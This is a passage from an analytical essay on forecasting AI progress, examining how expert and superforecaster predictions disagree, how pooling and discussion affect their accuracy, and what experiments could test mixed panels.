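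### Disagreeing about progress or about its consequences

Forecasts about AI may differ because people disagree about how quickly it will improve, or about how those improvements will affect the world. New evidence about AI capabilities bears directly only on the first disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) included a way to separate the two in a study of AI's economic effects, which it carried out with economists from several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

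Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked how likely rapid AI progress was, and then for forecasts of outcomes such as economic growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress. From these answers they could calculate what each person expected if progress was slow or moderate. (As in the other studies, most people declined to take part. More than 2,000 invitations to people at AI companies produced fewer than 30 participants.)

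The method relies on a standard rule about variance, a measure of how spread out a set of possible outcomes is. The researchers pool everyone's forecasts of an outcome $Y$, such as growth, and split the total spread according to the AI scenario $S$:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(E[Y \mid S]\big)}_{\text{between scenarios}} + \underbrace{E\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid S)\big]}_{\text{within scenarios}}.$$

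The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

Each also has some uncertainty within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 otherwise. Pooling the two gives a 25% chance of rapid progress, with average growth of 7.6% if it happens, 2.24% if it doesn't and 3.58% overall. (A's forecast counts for more in the rapid scenario because A thinks it likelier.) The variance between scenarios is

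$$0.25\,(7.6-3.58)^2 + 0.75\,(2.24-3.58)^2 \approx 5.39,$$

and the variance within them is about 0.66, so the choice of scenario accounts for 89% of the total.

It would be wrong to conclude that 89% of the *disagreement* is about AI progress. Most of that 89% is uncertainty that A and B each have about which scenario will happen, and it would remain even if they agreed on the odds. Splitting the variance further makes this clear:

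| Source of variance in the example | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the speed of AI progress | 78% |
| Disagreement about the speed of AI progress | 11% |
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% |

A and B disagree more than three times as much about progress as about its consequences. Yet learning that rapid progress was certain would widen the gap between their growth forecasts from 1.6 percentage points to 2, because B expects less growth from it. The gap would narrow to 0.4 points if they learned that rapid progress wasn't coming.

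The same thing could happen to real panels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in LEAP's summer 2026 wave, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year recently. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10% in that case. If rapid progress arrives, people who expect it to bring 5% growth and people who expect 10% will agree that it has arrived but disagree more about the economy than they did before.

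### Do events persuade better than arguments?

Here are the movements in these panels next to those in the 2023 collaboration:

| Panel | Interval | Forecast | First | Last | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, concerned group | 8 weeks | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |
| 2023, skeptical group | 8 weeks | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |
| Laboratory trial, all groups | 3 months | Outbreak in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.2% | −0.41 |
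| LEAP, experts | 9 months | AI's impact by 2040 | 7.86 | 8.06 | n/a |
| LEAP, superforecasters | 9 months | AI's impact by 2040 | 7.50 | 7.89 | n/a |

The biology panel's median moved more in log-odds than either 2023 median. In percentage points, it moved by 0.1, while the concerned group's median moved by 5. A larger share of people changed their forecasts in the 2023 debate (16 of 22, or 73%) than after the laboratory trial (35 of 65, or 54%). LEAP's ten-point scale can't be converted into log-odds or percentage points.

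The questions differ as much as the scales do. A better programming model is direct evidence about how much AI will matter by 2040, but only indirect evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A fair comparison would require a panel to forecast catastrophe before and after a year of AI news, and LEAP's organizers asked about catastrophe only in 2026. The participants differ too, because the 2023 organizers chose people for their disagreement, while LEAP's experts and superforecasters held fairly similar views from the start.

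The influence of news also overlaps with the influence of argument. The 2023 collaboration was built around argument, but some of its participants were reacting to the news. LEAP's panelists were surrounded by arguments about AI for nine months. Neither project had a group that avoided either the news or the arguments, so neither had a comparison group.

Events don't always change forecasts either. AI matched expert virologists years before most of the biology panel expected, but the median forecast in the next panel was unchanged.

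LEAP is large enough to test this properly. Before repeating a forecast, the organizers could randomly divide the panel into three groups. One would read a short account of a surprising new result, another would read the best case written by a panelist who disagrees with them, and the third would read nothing. Parry and colleagues could have used a similar design, showing half their respondents only the trial's results and the other half the results and everyone's forecasts. They could then have estimated how much of the narrowing came from seeing other people's forecasts rather than from the results themselves.

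## Whether combining the groups beats either alone

A government office that wants one number for the next two years of AI progress can average the forecasts of experts and superforecasters, even if the two groups disagree. Statisticians call this *pooling*. Or it can have the groups talk before they forecast, as the 2022 tournament did, and hope that each corrects the other's mistakes. But talking can reduce the benefit of pooling, because averaging helps when people make different mistakes, and conversation tends to make their mistakes more alike.

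### How averaging reduces error

Suppose both groups forecast the same long list of quantities, such as benchmark scores. One group's errors have a standard deviation of $s_1$, the other's have $s_2$, and the correlation between them is $r$. If neither group tends to guess too high or too low, the midpoint between their forecasts has an error variance of

$$\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + 2 r s_1 s_2}{4}.$$

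Let the better group have $s_1 = 1$ and the weaker one $s_2 = 1.2$, so that their own error variances are 1 and 1.44. If $r = 0.5$, the average scores 0.91 and beats the better group, even though half of it comes from the weaker one. If $r = 0.9$, the average scores 1.15, and the office would do better to ignore the weaker group. The break-even correlation here is 0.65. In general, writing $k$ for $s_2/s_1$, the average wins when $r < (3-k^2)/(2k)$:

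| Weaker group's typical error | The average beats the better group if the correlation is below |
|---|---|
| Same as the better group's | 1.00 |
| 10% larger | 0.81 |
| 20% larger | 0.65 |
| 50% larger | 0.25 |
| 73% larger | 0.00 |

AI specialists and superforecasters follow much of the same news, so their errors are probably quite strongly correlated. In that case, an equally weighted average of their forecasts beats the better group alone only if the two groups are about equally accurate.

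Panel size also affects accuracy. Suppose each person's error has a variance of 1, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a group and 0.3 across groups. The average of ten experts then has an error variance of 0.55. Adding ten more experts lowers it only to 0.525, because experts tend to make similar mistakes. Replacing five of the original ten with superforecasters lowers it to 0.45. A mixed panel of ten can therefore beat twenty experts, but only if the correlation is lower across groups. Comparing a mixed panel of twenty with ten experts would overstate the benefit of mixing, because some of the improvement would come from the larger panel.

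### Mistakes that both groups make

The formula assumes that each group's errors cancel out in the long run. If both groups guess too low by the same amount $b$, their average is also too low by $b$, and the expected squared error of each group and of the average rises by $b^2$. With a shared bias of 1 and $r = 0.5$, the better group in the example has an expected squared error of 2.00 and the average has 1.91. Averaging therefore removes less than 5% of the error, compared with 9% without the bias.

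Superforecasters and experts have both underestimated AI progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning, began a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted how well AI would do on two tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and that many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was far higher than nearly all of them had thought plausible. Experts had underestimated progress even more, so adding their forecasts would not have corrected the error.

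In a more recent example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right or fairly close on four benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The reasons given by a few dozen respondents suggest that many had not extended the existing trend, and that many had expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high scores. Taking the median limits the effect of one person's unusual view, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

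For any single quantity, the average of two forecasts can beat both of them only if the truth lies between them. If both are too low, the higher one wins. Yet averaging does come with a guarantee, since

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2 \le \frac{a^2+b^2}{2}$$

for any two errors $a$ and $b$. The squared error of the midpoint never exceeds the average of the two groups' squared errors, and the same is true of the Brier and logarithmic scores when one averages probabilities. So an office that can't tell which group is better should expect to do at least as well by averaging as by picking a group at random. It gives up the chance of choosing the winner in return for never being stuck with the loser.

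### Giving the better group more weight

Someone who knows the groups' records can do better than an even split. The weight on the better group that minimizes the error variance is

$$w = \frac{s_2^2 - r s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, the best weight is 68%, and the error variance falls from 0.91 to 0.87. With $r = 0.9$, the formula gives the better group 129% and the weaker group −29%. The negative weight is mathematically sound because the weaker group's forecast then serves mainly to indicate the errors both groups share. But using it in practice would be reckless because it depends on knowing $r$ very precisely, so the sensible choice is to use the better group alone.

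Anyone using these weights also assumes that the better group will stay better. In Steinhardt's contest, the machine learning researchers improved in the second year while the superforecasters kept guessing too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Steinhardt's own forecasts did well. The best model's 69.6% on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and its 86.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell at the 66th. Weights based on the first year would have favored the superforecasters in the second, when the researchers were learning from their mistakes.

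### The 38 questions that have resolved

The 2022 tournament is the best available comparison of experts and superforecasters who answered the same questions. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. They concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

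Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If individual scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile. But the medians did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that they beat one that assumed no change. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple formulas.

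The gain from taking medians shows that groups beat individuals, but not that a mixed group beats a uniform one. Averaging over more people could account for the whole improvement, and the institute's summary doesn't compare a mixed median with the medians of equally large panels of experts alone or superforecasters alone.

On AI, the results for each group suggest that mixing would have hurt. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened, with the midpoint as a rough stand-in for a mixed panel:

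| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 16.1% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Math Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 17.2% |

The experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters did in every row, so giving the superforecasters any weight would have raised the pool's penalty. The average logarithmic penalty is 1.55 for the experts, 1.94 for the mix and 2.60 for the superforecasters.

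The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Both groups again missed in the same direction, so a combined forecast would have been more accurate than the experts' but less accurate than the superforecasters'.

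These six results show that the better group can change with the subject, which is a reason to pool forecasts when a list of questions covers several subjects and nobody knows in advance which group will do better on each. They are not enough to conclude that experts should forecast AI and superforecasters should forecast everything else. The institute highlighted them because they were surprising, and the four AI questions are close to being one observation, since all of them depended on whether AI would improve faster than people expected in 2022. A group that was just more excited about AI would have won all four without knowing more about it.

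### Which average to use

For forecasts that are close together, the choice of pooling rule hardly matters. For AI catastrophe it matters a great deal. The two sides of the 2023 collaboration finished with medians of 0.12% and 20%. Their ordinary average is about 10%. If we convert the probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean, which is the same as averaging the log-odds, we get

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0012}{0.9988} \times \frac{0.20}{0.80}} \approx 0.0173,$$

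or a probability of about 1.7%. The median of all 22 participants is about 2.2%, halfway between the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group. It therefore depends on two unusual people and on the organizers' decision to recruit equal numbers from each side.

An ordinary average makes sense if one side is basically right and nobody knows which. A 50% chance that the risk is 0.12% and a 50% chance that it is 20% give an overall risk of 10%. By the same reasoning, someone who is 90% sure that the skeptics are right should still put the risk at 2.1%, almost 18 times the skeptics' own figure. The geometric mean makes more sense if the two numbers are noisy measurements of the same thing, with errors of about the same size in log-odds.

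Each rule also has a mathematical property that the other lacks. The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether the two sides combine their forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both sides learn something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their forecasts rise to about 0.5% and 50%, and the geometric mean is 6.5% in either order. The ordinary average is 25% if they update first, but 31% if they average first and then update the 10%. If people forecast two kinds of catastrophe that can't both happen, however, the ordinary averages for each kind sum to the average for the total, while geometric means of odds generally don't.

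Some forecasting platforms also *extremize*, which means pushing the pooled forecast toward 0 or 1, because an average can be too close to 50%. Metaculus has an algorithm that does this after weighting people by their records, according to *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. Suppose two people both start at 50%, then find separate pieces of evidence that take each of them to 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the combined forecast should be 84%, although every kind of average gives 70%. If they had both read the same article, 70% would be right.

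Extremizing goes badly wrong for AI catastrophe because it requires a shared starting point. For two people with independent evidence, the correct pooled odds are the product of their odds divided by the odds they both started from. Applied to 0.12% and 20%, this rule gives very different answers:

| Assumed shared starting point | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.27% |
| 0.1% | 23% |

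The first answer is below the skeptics' own median, and the last is above the concerned group's. Different starting assumptions best explain the size of the disagreement, so the groups have no shared starting point to put into the formula. Tuning a pooling rule on hundreds of resolved questions about elections and oil prices won't show whether it works for questions about human extinction. For a question like this, I would give a policymaker both medians and the reasons behind them.

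### When experts listened and got further from the truth

Unlike pooling, discussion changes individual forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the most striking change was in forecasts for 2030 of the largest AI experiment's computing cost. The AI experts started far above the superforecasters, but their median fell from $10 billion to $180 million, while the superforecasters' forecasts rose slightly.

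Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* collects the teams' written arguments. People who forecast low spending argued that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, that developers were running out of text to train on, and that cheaper chips would offset the growth of the models. One forecaster wondered whether researchers had spent so much recently just to show off. People who forecast high spending expected rich companies to keep competing, and spending to rise until it approached the economic value of the results.

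The low forecasts have turned out to be inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that Grok 4, a model Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. That is 2.7 times the experts' final forecast for 2030, more than five years early. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on xAI's vague public statements, but two methods of calculating the cost gave the same figure. Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier* and finds that the record training cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

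Nobody knows yet whether $10 billion was a good forecast. In proportional terms, it will be closer than $180 million if the costliest training run by the end of 2030 exceeds about $1.3 billion. Even if the record was still $490 million in mid-2026, growth of 25% a year would be enough to reach that level. Epoch AI's *Rising costs training frontier AI models* projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the earlier trend continued. So the experts probably moved much further from the truth.

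The forecasts for 2024 were also too low, at least among superforecasters. Their final median was $35 million, while the median for experts of all kinds was $60 million. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest run of 2023, GPT-4, was already $60 million, though *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* fairly notes that participants stopped forecasting in October 2022, when it was unclear how much OpenAI was spending on it. For 2024, Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* implies that OpenAI spent about $480 million on all its final training runs combined. The experts' $60 million would be correct only if the largest run made up just an eighth of that total.

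One team drew a bad forecast from a good argument. It noted that if costs had kept growing at their pre-2018 rate, a single run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, which not even the biggest companies could afford. The team was right that such growth had to stop, but growth could be far slower and still be fast. By Hadshar's calculation, the superforecasters' answers implied that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts' implied 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI's analysis of past spending suggested 34% to 91%.

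Other forecasts depend on these numbers. Hadshar put the participants' answers into an Epoch AI model of when AI will make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, but 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters', mostly because both groups expected slower growth in spending. The participants' direct forecasts were much lower than the model's, though. With their inputs, the model gave such growth by 2070 a probability of 65% for experts and 53% for superforecasters, but when asked directly, experts said 16% and superforecasters said 3.75%.

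The tournament had small samples, dropouts and no comparison group, so this case is weaker evidence against discussion than it looks. Still, one would expect this pattern if a smaller group deferred to a larger, more confident one.

Discussion can damage a pool even when it makes everyone in it more accurate. Take the two groups from the start of this section, with $r = 0.5$ and an average that scores 0.91. Suppose that talking cuts each group's typical error by 10%, to 0.9 and 1.08, but raises the correlation to 0.9 because everyone now relies on the same arguments. The average then scores

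$$\frac{0.9^2 + 1.08^2 + 2(0.9)(0.9)(1.08)}{4} \approx 0.93,$$

which is slightly worse than before. An organizer who asked participants whether the discussion had helped them would hear, correctly, that it had. For this reason, organizers should keep the private first forecasts and score a pool of those against a pool of the final ones.

### Evidence from geopolitics, intelligence and disease

In other fields too, few studies seem to test mixed groups directly against uniform ones. Most of the evidence compares experts with forecasters. These comparisons help estimate how much worse the weaker group is, but not how strongly the two groups' errors are correlated.

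The best-known comparison, from the US intelligence tournament, was between the Good Judgment Project's pooled forecasts and a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded. It is often cited as showing that superforecasters beat the analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts had classified information. According to technicalities and colleagues, the project took recent forecasts from selected people, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and then extremized the result. A market with little trading may be a worse way of combining opinions, in which case the analysts could have been nearly as good as the forecasters. Analysts may also have trusted secret information too much because it was secret.

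The researchers chose that pooling method after seeing how the methods performed, which would normally exaggerate its advantage. The exaggeration is probably small here, since several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it. This suggests that the exact formula matters much less when pooling many skilled people's forecasts on ordinary geopolitical questions than it does for AI catastrophe. These results don't show whether adding analysts to the pool would have helped.

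Forecasters and health professionals were about equally accurate on infectious disease. This is encouraging for mixed panels, because the average of two equally accurate groups beats either alone unless their errors are perfectly correlated. The COVID-19 forecasts of 2020 are less encouraging, since using two separate teams gave little protection against a shared mistake about total deaths. However, those teams were not meant to represent different professions.

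The laboratory trial of virology novices is the closest thing to a resolved comparison of a mixed panel with its parts. For novices who could use AI, the whole panel's median forecast missed the success rate by about 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for the superforecasters and 35 for the virologists. For novices with only the internet, it missed by 5 points, compared with 1 and 23. All the groups guessed too high, so the whole panel's error again fell between those of the two groups. The panels differed in size, but adding more virologists would not have brought their average forecast down to the true figure.

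### Where pairing should help

An even mix of experts and superforecasters is most likely to beat either group alone when the two are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. It may help, for example, in predicting whether a government will restrict an AI model within a year. A specialist who knows what the model can do might guess too high, and a superforecaster who knows how rarely legislatures act quickly might guess too low, so the truth could well lie between them. The mix is less likely to help in predicting next year's score on a math benchmark, because the superforecaster has less to add and both groups have tended to guess too low.

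Discussion is more useful when one side has a fact the other lacks and can prove it. A misread question or an overlooked test result is easy to correct, but the argument over training costs was about whether a trend would continue, and the more skeptical side could sound careful while being wrong.

Adding a trend line to a panel may also be more useful than adding another type of person. Extending the trend would have helped on Cybench, and the tournament's medians did not beat trend extrapolation on the resolved questions. Social pressure to agree also can't change a formula's output. But someone still has to choose the trend, and the one that led to $200 billion would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds.

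When two groups make forecasts about 2100, organizers can see that they disagree, but can't calculate the correlation between their errors or find out which group is more biased until the outcomes are known. The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

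### The experiment nobody has run

Researchers could use existing forecasts to test whether pooling the groups improves accuracy. They would take the private first forecasts on the tournament's resolved questions and repeatedly draw simulated panels of ten experts, ten superforecasters, or five of each. Comparing the accuracy of the median forecasts from thousands of these panels would show whether mixed panels do better than single-group panels of the same size. Restricting the draws to people who answered the same questions early on would leave a small sample, especially of AI specialists, but the result would still be more informative than the overall medians.

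To learn whether AI experts and superforecasters should discuss their forecasts with each other, researchers need a new experiment. They could recruit equal numbers of each and randomly assign them to groups of four experts, four superforecasters, or two of each. Everyone would first forecast the same 40 questions privately. Each group would then discuss a random half of the questions, and its members would reconsider the other half alone for the same amount of time. Finally, everyone would forecast all 40 again in private. The questions that people reconsidered alone would show how much of any improvement came from reconsidering rather than from discussion.

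The researchers should choose their pooling rule in advance and score every group against both a trend line and the median of its own first forecasts. Mixed groups might start out ahead, which would favor pooling. They might start level but gain more from discussion, which would suggest that AI experts and forecasters learn from each other. Or their members might improve while the group median gets worse, as in the calculation above.

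Because people in a group influence each other, the study's sample size is the number of groups. With 17 groups of each type (204 people, half of them superforecasters), the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between group scores. Detecting a difference half that size takes about 64 groups of each type, or 768 people. The superforecasters would be harder to find, since LEAP has only 60. Expert time is probably more expensive, so the researchers should also report accuracy per dollar. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* includes the complaint that good data on the trade-off between a crowd's size and its skill are hard to find.

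A poor choice of questions could ruin the study more easily than a shortage of participants. If all 40 questions were about benchmarks and AI had another surprisingly good year, the most optimistic group would win, whatever its skill. The questions should therefore also cover prices, regulation, accidents and how many people use AI, and the researchers should repeat the exercise over several years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* already proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Those tournaments could also randomly assign some participants to mixed groups at little extra cost.
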